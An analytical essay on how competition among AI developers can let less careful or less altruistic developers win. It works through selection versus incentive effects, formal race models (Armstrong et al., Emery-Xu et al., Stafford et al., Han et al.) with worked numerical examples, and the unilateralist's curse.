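# How less careful or less altruistic developers may come to lead in powerful AI, and what follows for who should control narrow but powerful systems

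## How the makeup of the leading developers can raise risk

Frontier developers are the companies and state projects whose AI models are among the most capable. Several of them hope to build transformative AI, which means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a system could do great harm if its developer makes mistakes, and some developers take more care than others to avoid them. If that care slows developers down, the first to succeed may be less careful than the average developer that tried. The chance of a catastrophe would then be higher than if a developer of average care had succeeded first. If moral concerns keep some people out of the field, those who stay and succeed may also care less about others.

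In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that actors willing to discard safety may be the first to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). They give this as a reason for the United States and China not to race. Others use the same concern to argue for speed. In a 2023 Time essay disputing the comparison of AI with an arms race, Katja Grace described the fear that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one will take the lead. The claim therefore does not settle policy by itself, and it needs to be stated precisely.

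### The terms

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He listed three kinds of system that would probably qualify. The first could do all the work of human scientists, without help, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. The second could do, at similar cost, the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment or more than half of its wages in 2016. The third is a technology that consists largely of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that drives the transition directly.

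None of this requires a humanlike mind. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contrasts "transformative AI" with "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence", which direct attention to systems that resemble people or can do nearly everything. Karnofsky deliberately defined the term so that it could include a system that outperforms people in only a few domains, if those domains matter enough. The bar is still very high. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky wrote for, later published a note to distinguish what it meant by the term from looser talk of "transformative technologies" and a fourth industrial revolution.

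Here, carefulness means how much speed or profit a developer gives up to lower the chance of a catastrophe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists steps a developer might take: test a system's safety and security during development, study its likely social effects before release, delay the release if doubts remain, and abandon a project that cannot meet a high standard. Each uses staff and money that could have gone into a faster or less restricted product.

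Altruism is how much weight a developer gives to outsiders' interests when it decides what to do with its AI. Altruistic developers are often careful too, but one that thinks the danger is small may be careless, and a selfish developer may be very careful because a disaster would ruin it along with everyone else. Even if a careful winner avoids an accident, it may use its system only for its own benefit, which is also a bad outcome.

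A developer's catastrophe probability is the chance that its AI causes a disaster, given that this developer is first. Carefulness lowers this probability, other things equal, but skill and luck also affect it, so spending on safety is only a rough guide to it.

### Incentives, selection, and who takes part

People who worry about competition in AI often run together three ways in which it can raise risk.

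The familiar risk from competition is the incentive effect, which makes each developer less careful than it would otherwise be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built the best-known formal model of this, in which teams skimp on precautions to finish first. Askell and colleagues describe it as a collective action problem in which many companies would prefer a safer level of development, but each fears being worse off if it adopts that level alone. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable system can offset this pressure, and that competition does not always reduce safety.

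The selection effect is the change in risk that comes from which developer reaches powerful AI first, with each developer's conduct held fixed. It can raise risk without anyone becoming less careful, if the careless developers were already faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this mechanism among firms, where those that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against those that put speed first.

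*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contains a case that helps distinguish incentive effects from selection effects. One company cuts its safety testing, the others feel they must match it, and all of them end up spending less on safety than they would like while keeping roughly the same places in the race. Competition raises risk here through incentives alone, without changing which developers lead.

The makeup of a field changes as developers, and the people who work for them, join or leave. A forum post titled *Devil's Advocate* considers what happens if conscientious people are urged to avoid a dangerous field and all of them do. If qualified people are scarce, the field slows down, and if it falls below a critical mass of contributors, it may stop making progress. But if it already has that critical mass, progress continues and the people making it are, on average, less conscientious than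 before. The author believes that AI has passed this point and so encourages thoughtful people to join the strongest teams. A commenter replies that their presence wouldn't help, because conscientiousness affects only whether someone refuses to build a system, not whether they can make it safe, and no one can refuse for long while keeping a job at a company that exists to build it. Much of the disagreement is about whether a marginally better-run laboratory is marginally more likely to avoid disaster.

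Confusing the pressure to cut corners with a selection effect leads to the wrong remedy. A rule that binds every developer equally may relieve the pressure, but it would do less about selection if the careless firms were ahead for a reason other than cutting corners, such as having more money. Neither effect settles whether a conscientious engineer should take a job at a leading developer.

### The formula

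*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the winner's level of safety determines the likelihood of disaster. Nobody knows who will win until the race ends, so the overall risk is the average likelihood of disaster across the possible winners, weighted by each one's chance of winning.

Write *p*ᵢ for developer *i*'s chance of being first and *c*ᵢ for its catastrophe probability. With *n* developers, one of whom will be first:

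Overall risk = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*c*ₙ

Now compare this with a lottery in which every developer has the same chance, 1/*n*. The risk in the lottery is just the plain average of the catastrophe probabilities, *c̄*. The selection effect is the difference:

Selection effect = overall risk − *c̄* = Σ (*p*ᵢ − 1/*n*) *c*ᵢ

The chances of being first add up to one, so the terms (*p*ᵢ − 1/*n*) add up to zero. Subtracting the same number, *c̄*, from every *c*ᵢ therefore leaves the total unchanged:

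Selection effect = Σ (*p*ᵢ − 1/*n*)(*c*ᵢ − *c̄*) = *n* × Cov(*p*, *c*)

Cov(*p*, *c*) is the covariance of *p* and *c*, which measures whether they rise and fall together (calculated here by dividing by *n*). It is positive when developers who are more likely to be first also tend to be more likely to cause a disaster, and negative when they tend to be safer. It is zero if all developers are equally dangerous or equally likely to be first.

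### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up to show the arithmetic. Three hypothetical developers, A, B and C, have catastrophe probabilities of 5, 15 and 40 percent. Their relative speeds are 1, 1.25 and 1.5, and each one's chance of being first is proportional to its speed.

| Developer | Catastrophe probability | Relative speed | Chance of being first | Contribution to overall risk |
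|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1 | 26.7% | 1.3 points |
| B | 15% | 1.25 | 33.3% | 5.0 points |
| C | 40% | 1.5 | 40.0% | 16.0 points |
| All three | average 20% | | 100% | 22.3% |

The overall risk is 22.3 percent against a plain average of 20, so selection adds 2.3 percentage points. Nobody behaved worse to produce them.

The effect can also lower the risk. Suppose A has better engineers or more computing power, and its speed is 2. Its chance of being first rises from 27 to 42 percent, C's drops from 40 to 32 percent, and the overall risk falls to 18.7 percent, which is below the average. The risk is below the average whenever A's speed is above about 1.58, only a little faster than C's 1.5. So selection can favour a careful developer even when its precautions slow it down, if its other advantages are large enough.

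The size of the effect depends heavily on how much luck the race involves. If the chance of winning is proportional to speed, a developer that is 50 percent faster than another is only 50 percent more likely to win. If the fastest developer always won, C would be certain to win in the original example, and the risk would be 40 percent and the selection effect 20 points, with the same speeds. Putting a number on the effect therefore requires knowing how reliably a lead turns into a win, which is much harder to estimate than who is ahead today.

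If fiercer competition adds five percentage points to every developer's probability of catastrophe but leaves their speeds unchanged, the average probability rises to 25 percent and the overall risk to 27.3 percent. The selection effect is still 2.3 points. The five-point increase is the incentive effect, and it comes entirely from worse conduct.

A new developer changes the overall risk mostly by changing the average risk across developers. If a fourth developer joins the original three with a speed of 1 and a catastrophe probability of 60 percent, the overall risk rises from 22.3 to 30.3 percent. The plain average rises from 20 to 30 percent, so the selection effect, which is the gap between the two, falls from 2.3 points to 0.3. An analyst who looked only at the selection effect would conclude that things had improved, so it is best to report the overall risk alongside it.

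### When selection does harm

Selection raises the risk in the way described here only if four conditions hold: developers differ in how careful they are, those differences persist, being less careful makes a developer faster, and being first matters. These conditions need different kinds of evidence.

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The survey shows a range of attitudes but gives little evidence about the range among developers with a serious chance of winning. Those are the developers that matter, because a reckless project without money or computing power has a *p* close to zero and adds almost nothing to the overall risk. Counting such projects as contenders would also distort the comparison, because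 they would raise the plain average and make selection look benign. Better evidence would come from comparing the leading developers' conduct, including how long they test, what they refuse to release, and whether they have ever accepted a costly delay. Their conduct may differ less than their rhetoric. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence on how well these work over the long term.

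The selection effect depends on developers continuing to differ in how careful they are. A careful developer that fears losing may lower its standards to those of its rivals. In the invented example, if A and B both dropped to C's level, the selection effect would vanish and the overall risk would be 40 percent. A small selection effect is therefore not reassuring if it is small because the incentive effect has made careful developers less careful.

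A developer may also be careless because of its place in the race, with little connection to its character. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this effect among its players. If real developers behave the same way, the careless ones at any moment will tend to be those who are behind, and they threaten the outcome only if carelessness lets them catch up. Askell and colleagues, drawing on economic models of research races without a finish line, note that a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. Finding out whether a developer's carelessness persists therefore requires following the same developers through changes of rank, money and staff, not just comparing them at one moment.

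Most writers assume that less careful developers move faster. Rendall and colleagues state that building artificial general intelligence without regard to safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A developer that skips a test can use the time and computers for something else. The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) makes the assumption that less care means more speed an explicit premise and gives more reasons for it. Failed safety checks force developers to trace faults and retrain models, investors may prefer firms that spend on capability, and a cautious firm may turn down lucrative contracts. The post nevertheless calls the premise perhaps the weakest in its argument, and concedes that the top laboratories are similar in capability despite their differences over safety.

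*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) compares two kinds of safety work with very different commercial results. A firm that stopped its models from presenting invented claims as fact would gain a substantial advantage, since unreliability keeps customers from using AI where the stakes are high. Work on rare catastrophes brings no such clear reward. The market is therefore least likely to reward the kind of carefulness that matters most here, and a developer's reputation for reliable products is poor evidence that it takes this kind of care.

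The size of the gap between developers also matters. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) warned that publishing source code and scientific results could bring competitors closer together, making it more likely that no one can win while using a safety method that slows them down. A developer with a two-year lead can spend six months on extra tests and still finish first, but one with a three-month lead cannot. Useful evidence would therefore measure how much time, staff and computing power precautions require, and compare that with the gaps between developers. Researchers can then use formal models to work out what follows from these figures, but the models cannot supply the figures themselves.

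*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* argues that significant first-mover advantages are already driving up research spending among frontier developers. Askell and colleagues are less sure that such advantages exist in AI. A later entrant can learn from the leader's research, wait until the market and regulations are clearer, and adapt more easily. Some studies of other industries find that these benefits often outweigh those of moving first. The competition may also have no end point, with developers continually trying to stay ahead.

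The formula holds only if the first transformative system determines whether there is a catastrophe, which depends on more than commercial advantage. Rendall and colleagues consider it a key issue whether the winner could turn a technical lead into a decisive advantage over everyone else, and they report that some analysts think espionage would soon eliminate any lead. Relevant evidence includes how quickly rivals have matched earlier advances, how well developers protect their models from theft, and whether a short lead could grow quickly once AI systems do much of the research.

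If leads are short and followers can do as much damage as the leader, it matters less who is first. A careful leader then offers little protection, because the danger comes from the least cautious developer able to act. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, give the example of research groups that could each release an AI system with dangerous biological skills. One group that thinks the benefits outweigh the risks is enough for a release, even if all the others disagree.

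## Race models: when cutting precautions helps a developer win

Later researchers added luck, waiting, imitation and differences between competitors to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. These models differ on who takes the risks, and only some contain a selection effect that favours careless developers.

### The basic race

In the original model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *x*, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *x* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − *s*.

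The maximum ability, µ, determines how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops every precaution gains one point. If µ is 10, one point rarely changes the winner. If µ is 0.5, a team with no ability and no precautions beats even the most able team that takes every precaution.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

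Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also use enmity to model races between states, and give two reasons why it might be high. The states may already be hostile, or the technology may be so powerful that losing to anyone would be dangerous. Even bitter enemies have little reason to take large risks for a less important technology, such as a slightly better fighter jet.

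Each team picks the safety level with the best expected payoff, given what the others do. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

**No information.** Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* and losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is an extra ε of disaster risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when:

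*s* = µ / (*en*)

Disaster probability = 1 − µ / (*en*)

If µ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety and the disaster probability is zero.

**Private information.** Now each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Suppose every team sets its safety at a fraction *k* of its capability. A team with capability *x* then scores (1 − *k*)*x*, and cutting safety by ε raises its rank as much as adding ε/(1 − *k*) of capability would. Balancing this gain against the added risk gives *k* = 1/(*en* − *e* + 1). Stronger teams therefore take more care. Weaker teams have less reason to, because they seldom win, and cutting safety harms a team only if it wins.

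The winner's capability averages µ*n*/(*n* + 1), so as long as µ is no more than *en* − *e* + 1:

Disaster probability = 1 − µ*n* / [(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)]

For larger µ the ablest teams reach complete safety, and the probability is (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ / [(*n* + 1)µⁿ].

**Public information.** When everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is the gap Δ between the top two teams. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing less than *s* − Δ, which is also the most it can then expect to gain. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is above 1. The average gap is µ/(*n* + 1), and for µ up to *e* this gives:

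Disaster probability = 1 − µ / [*e*(*n* + 1)]

For larger µ, add (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / [*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ].

The table applies these formulas to four races.

| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, µ = 3, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 15% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 30% |

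These percentages follow from the assumed payoffs, so they are more useful for comparison than as forecasts. Halving enmity or making ability matter more lowers the risk in every row. Teams are safest when they know nothing, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Five teams are more dangerous than two here, although researchers dispute how far that holds in general.

### Why the careful team doesn't lose

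All the teams in this model have the same preferences, and the most capable team wins in every case, so the model does not show that reckless teams beat careful ones. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because it would win anyway. All the danger in the table therefore comes from the incentive effect.

With no information, every team is equally safe, so the risk is the same whoever wins. The most capable team wins under private information, and it is also the most careful. In a race between two teams with µ and *e* both equal to 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The probability of catastrophe is 75 percent for the average team and averages 67 percent for the winner, so the race is about 8 points less risky than it would be if the winner were drawn at random.

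Public information also favours the more careful team. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that in a two-team race, the runner-up's safety is (1 − *e*) times the leader's, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, the runner-up takes no precautions and still loses.

Someone who accepts this model has a reason to reduce enmity or to direct research towards methods where cutting corners gains little, both of which Armstrong and colleagues suggest. The model gives no reason to favour one team over another for its character, because the teams differ only in ability.

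### Adding fixed differences in care

A race can select against careful teams only if teams differ in care in ways that ability doesn't fully explain. The following example uses invented numbers with the original model's scoring rule.

Team A always chooses a safety level of 0.9 and team B always chooses 0.6, so their catastrophe probabilities are 10 and 40 percent and the average is 25. Both get their capabilities by chance as before. Team A starts 0.3 points behind because of its extra precautions, and wins only if its capability exceeds B's by more than that:

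Chance that B wins = 1 − (µ − 0.3)² / (2µ²)

| | µ = 1 | µ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the less careful team wins | 75.5% | 59.5% |
| Overall risk | 32.7% | 27.9% |
| Average of the two teams | 25% | 25% |

Selection adds nearly 8 percentage points at µ = 1 but about 3 at µ = 3, because the same head start determines the winner in fewer races when µ is higher.

For any two teams whose safety levels differ by *d* (with *d* no greater than µ), the selection effect is *d*²/µ − *d*³/(2µ²), or roughly *d*²/µ when *d* is small. Halving the gap from 0.3 to 0.15 at µ = 1 cuts the effect from 7.7 points to 2.1. The effect shrinks faster than the gap because a smaller gap makes the careless team both less likely to win and less harmful if it does. Small differences in care between leading developers would therefore matter much less than large ones.

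The illustration assumes that A keeps its standards while losing three races in four. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption in an extension of their model, where states differ in how much they mind a disaster and respond to each other. A state that minds more, which they take to be a democracy, chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, so a careless rival raises the risk even in races it loses.

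They draw each state's attitude to disaster independently of its capability, so careless states don't tend to be more capable than careful ones. They prove that the race as a whole becomes safer, or at least no less safe, as disasters become worse for the states on average. They don't separate the risk due to who wins from the risk due to changed conduct. They think democracies would be more careful because democracies try harder to avoid casualties in war, but that is weak evidence about how a government would run an AI project.

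### Luck and knowledge of rivals

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability:

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

The parameter *m* is called the decisiveness of the race. When *m* = 0, every developer is equally likely to win, and as *m* grows, the model approaches the original one.

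The selection effect grows as luck matters less, as in the earlier example of three developers. Suppose the invented teams A and B are equally capable and differ only in their precautions. Raising *m* from 1 to 6 increases the less careful team's chance of winning from 57 to 86 percent and the overall risk from 27 to 36 percent.

In a highly decisive race, where a small advantage nearly guarantees victory, a state also has a strong reason to give up safety for that advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are more dangerous under most of the conditions they examine.

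Luck has two opposing effects on risk when states have private information. The weaker state is still the less careful one, but it now sometimes wins, which raises the risk compared with the original model, where the careful, capable team always won. But cutting safety also improves a state's chances less when luck matters, so both states take more care. Overall, races with private information are safer when they are less decisive, unless the risk was already zero.

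In the original model, Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity is high, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only in highly decisive races. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, public knowledge is safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that.

Public knowledge of states' abilities gives those that are far apart less reason to compete, but it leads close rivals to cut precautions to get ahead. When the race is less decisive, close rivals gain less from cutting precautions, and the benefit of discouraging hopeless competitors outweighs the harm from close races. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as private knowledge, but a real developer can hardly avoid learning something about its own ability.

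Nobody can measure *m* directly in a real race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest using competitors' confidence about future progress as an indicator, and they apply this to the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the United States greatly increased its spending. It later carried out the first test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

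Their example of private information is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. The case shows how a false belief about being behind can speed up a competition. It is less useful as evidence about precautions, because a country can build more missiles without making each one less safe. Both examples illustrate the model without testing it.

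### When the leader waits and the laggard gambles

In the races described so far, each competitor chooses its safety level once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which competitors can wait and learn. Each of two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, with some chance of moving up a level in every period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger.

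Which state takes the risk depends on enmity and on how well the laggard's less advanced technology works. If enmity is moderate or that technology is poor, the laggard waits. If it then catches up, the danger grows, because both states have technology worth deploying. If enmity is high and the less advanced technology works fairly well, *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that the laggard will take the risk. Catching up then reduces the danger, because more knowledge lets the laggard reach the same performance more safely.

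Within limits, high enmity can make up for poorer technology, and vice versa. A laggard won't deploy hopeless technology however much it hates its rival, and it won't gamble even with good technology if it hardly minds losing.

The laggard's gamble can make the leader less careful too. A disaster caused by the laggard would harm both, so the leader may deploy a riskier version of its AI than it would like, to end the race before that happens. An observer at that point would see two careless states, even though only the laggard was willing to gamble at the start.

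A less careful state can also come first despite knowing less, which never happens in the original model. When both states deploy in the same period, the one with the more powerful version gets the first chance to win. The laggard gets its chance if the leader waits, or if the leader's attempt fails without causing a disaster.

These results appear to conflict with those of Emery-Xu and colleagues, who found that close races are the most dangerous when capabilities are public and the race is decisive. The ability to wait probably explains much of the difference. Two equal competitors that must finish the race at once have a strong incentive to cut corners. If they can wait, each still has a fair chance of being first to a version that is both powerful and safe. So the size of a lead alone isn't enough to determine whether helping a laggard catch up would make things safer. Stafford and colleagues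 warn against such help and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, higher enmity never lowers the risk.

The model also gives a reason why a developer's carelessness can depend on its place in the race. A developer that gambles while behind might become careful after catching up.

### How unsafe conduct spreads by imitation

A developer may also copy whatever seems to have worked for others instead of calculating its best response. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players imitate those who earn more.

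Players meet in pairs and race through a fixed number of development steps towards a large prize. A safe player moves at speed 1 and pays for its precautions. An unsafe player pays nothing and moves at a speed *v* greater than 1, but with probability *r* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Some players always act safely, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. After racing, players compare earnings and tend to adopt the strategy of whoever earned more.

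When the race is short, the final prize is worth more than everything earned along the way. The table gives average earnings per step for *v* = 1.5 and *r* = 0.6, ignoring the small costs and benefits of individual steps. One unit of earnings is the prize divided by the number of steps a safe player needs.

| Earnings of | Against a safe player | Against an unsafe player |
|---|---|---|
| A safe player | 0.5 | 0 |
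| An unsafe player | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If both players are safe, they share the prize and earn 0.5 each. If only one is unsafe, it always wins, and it earns 0.6 on average after allowing for a 40 percent chance of losing everything. Each player does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, but if both are unsafe they earn only 0.3 each on average.

The general conditions follow from the same four payoffs. Two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones if 1/2 > (1 − *r*)*v*/2, which means *r* > 1 − 1/*v*. The strategy that tends to take over a large population is the one with the higher total payoff against the two kinds of opponent. Unsafe conduct has the higher total if 3(1 − *r*)*v*/2 > 1/2, which means *r* < 1 − 1/(3*v*).

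At *v* = 1.5, these boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. When the setback risk is below 0.33, unsafe conduct spreads and the players are better off. Between the two values, unsafe conduct spreads even though everyone would earn more by being safe. Above 0.78, safe conduct spreads without regulation. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should restrain unsafe development only in the middle range.

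That conclusion depends on their measure of social welfare, which is the average earnings of the players. They also consider setbacks that hit several competitors, but the measure leaves out people who aren't in the race. A 20 percent chance of a failed product may be worth taking for a developer, but judging the same chance of a catastrophe for everyone else would require counting the losses of people outside the race. Their lower boundary is therefore a poor guide to regulating catastrophic risks.

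Unlike the original race, the model has a selection effect. In a short race between a safe player and an unsafe one, the unsafe one always wins. If the setback represents a catastrophe and *r* is 0.6, the winner's probability of catastrophe is 60 percent, while the average for the two players is 30 percent. The selection effect disappears as others copy the winners, because everyone becomes unsafe.

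In a very long race, the final prize matters less than the earnings from each step, and safe players generally do better. At low levels of risk, players may even be more cautious than is good for their own average earnings. How long developers expect the race to last can therefore affect whether they gain from being careless.

All the players in this model race against each other on equal terms. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) changed that in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* by placing players on networks. In their simulations, the results barely change when everyone has the same number of connections. But when a few players have many connections and most have few, unsafe conduct becomes much less common in short races, though it doesn't disappear.

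In short races, the best-connected players tend to choose safety, and others imitate them because they earn more in total from having more encounters. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each player's earnings by its number of connections, nearly all the improvement in safety disappears. The improvement therefore depends on the best-connected players being richer and so more widely copied.

They also fix some of the best-connected players so that they always act safely, whatever the consequences for them. In short races, a few of these players move many others towards acting safely. In long races among 1,000 players, fixing only the most connected one is usually enough to make everyone act safely, even when taking more risks would have produced better outcomes. If a short race has too few committed players, giving them extra money or speed doesn't make up for the shortage.

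This suggests that a committed, careful developer could do good by example if it is prominent enough. But the players differ in their connections, and none has a lasting preference for safety apart from the few whose behaviour is fixed. The simulations also involve 100 or more players who repeatedly copy one another, which fits a broad industry better than the few frontier developers, whose managers may have no time to learn from earlier races.

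### When safety work adds speed or value

All these models build in a trade-off between safety and winning. In practice safety work can prevent delays, make a product more reliable and attract customers. If safety work helps a developer win, selection should favour careful developers.

Stafford and colleagues accept that the most advantageous design may sometimes also reduce some of the shared risks. They claim only that serious trade-offs are common enough to deserve study. In the original model, cutting corners gains little when µ is large, but safety can never make a team faster, because every increase in *s* lowers the team's score.

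Suppose that in the invented race between A and B, µ is 1 and A's extra precautions still take 0.3 points from A, but also add some points by increasing capability. If they add 0.15 points, the less careful team's chance of winning falls from 75.5 to 64 percent and the overall risk falls from 32.7 to 29 percent. If they add 0.3, the teams are equally likely to win and the selection effect is zero. If they add 0.4, the less careful team wins only 40.5 percent of the time and the overall risk drops to 22 percent, below the two teams' average of 25 percent.

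The objection is therefore correct about precautions that give a developer a net competitive advantage. But any competitive developer has a reason to take those, whether or not it cares about safety. Developers that care more about safety will differ from the rest mainly in taking precautions that put them at a net disadvantage, and the trade-off applies to those precautions. A company can profit from a lot of safety work that makes its systems more reliable and still lose time on the tests that matter most here, which are those for rare catastrophes. The objection is stronger if some developers overlook profitable safety work, since careful developers would then gain an advantage over them.

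Whether precautions are profitable also depends on how likely customers are to discover unsafe work and refuse the product, which Han and colleagues include in their model. In their long-race example, the market is worth 4 units per step, precautions cost 1, and an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. With no chance of discovery, a safe developer facing an unsafe one earns 0.6 per step, while the unsafe one earns 2.4 before any setback. If the chance of discovery is one half, the safe developer earns 1.8 and the unsafe one 1.2, so the safe developer now earns more even though neither has become more altruistic.

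Discovery of unsafe conduct could also slow the whole field. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it may lengthen the race, but their model leaves this out. Both points apply only if unsafe work comes to light before the race ends, which may not happen if the skipped test was for a rare catastrophe.

Successful safety research may lead developers to take more risks, which Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead of the other. When deploying the most powerful available version carries a disaster risk somewhat above 20 percent, both states hold off, and if the laggard catches up they deploy only the weaker version. When the risk is below about 17 percent, both deploy their most powerful version at every stage. Research that lowered the risk from just above 20 percent to just below 17 would therefore make a disaster more likely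 overall. A larger improvement would bring the total risk down again. Where enmity is high enough that states are already deploying their riskiest systems, making those systems safer helps straight away.

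## Models in which the least cautious developer sets the risk for all

In the races described so far, a careless developer does harm by winning or by pushing its rivals to take fewer precautions. But where any one of several developers could cause a disaster that hits everyone, the least cautious developer sets the risk for all, even if it is slower than its rivals. That developer may have underestimated the danger, or it may value the prize more than the others.

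### One mistaken judgement is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group in which each member can carry out an initiative alone, with effects on everyone. All the members want only the common good, and the initiative has the same value whoever carries it out. They disagree only because their estimates of that value contain random errors. If each acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

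Write *V* for the true value of the initiative and *F* for the cumulative distribution of the errors, so that *F*(*z*) is the chance that an error is at most *z*. If the initiative is harmful, a single member holds back with probability *F*(−*V*). For *N* members with independent errors:

Probability that at least one proceeds = 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A member then proceeds only if their error is above 1, which happens 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one member proceeds is 29 percent for two members, 50 percent for four, 58 percent for five and 82 percent for ten. No member is biased towards acting, and the average of their estimates would be a good guide. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to overshoot by more as the group grows.

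The person who proceeds may therefore be as well-intentioned as everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and at first decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. It is still debatable whether he was wrong to speak. Thomas Austin made a clearer mistake when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. He expected little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

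Some AI developers also fear a worse rival. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) calls it "benevolent preemption" when a developer hurries because it thinks its rivals' safety measures are worse than its own, and attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Tan links it to the unilateralist's curse, but the two match only loosely, because in the original model it makes no difference who acts, whereas each of these developers believes that AI would be safer in its own hands. Mistakes still matter in both cases, and if five developers each believe they are the safest, at least four of them are wrong.

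Developers also stand to profit from going ahead, which the model leaves out. If self-interest raised all five estimates by half a unit, each developer would wrongly proceed 31 percent of the time, and at least one would do so 84 percent of the time.

The curse can also block something good. Suppose a joint pause would be worth +1 but requires the consent of all five developers. If each wrongly refuses 16 percent of the time, the pause fails 58 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare such cases to the veto power of each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council.

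### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become reluctant enough to act alone that the group no longer acts too often. The most obvious way to do this is to share evidence and reasoning until they agree. However, the members may not know who the others are, sharing the information may itself be the dangerous step, and people often still disagree after a full discussion.

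A member can discount their own optimism without talking to anyone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner often overpays because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding below their own estimate. In the same way, someone deciding whether to proceed can ask what the initiative is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful, because their decision changes the outcome only in that case.

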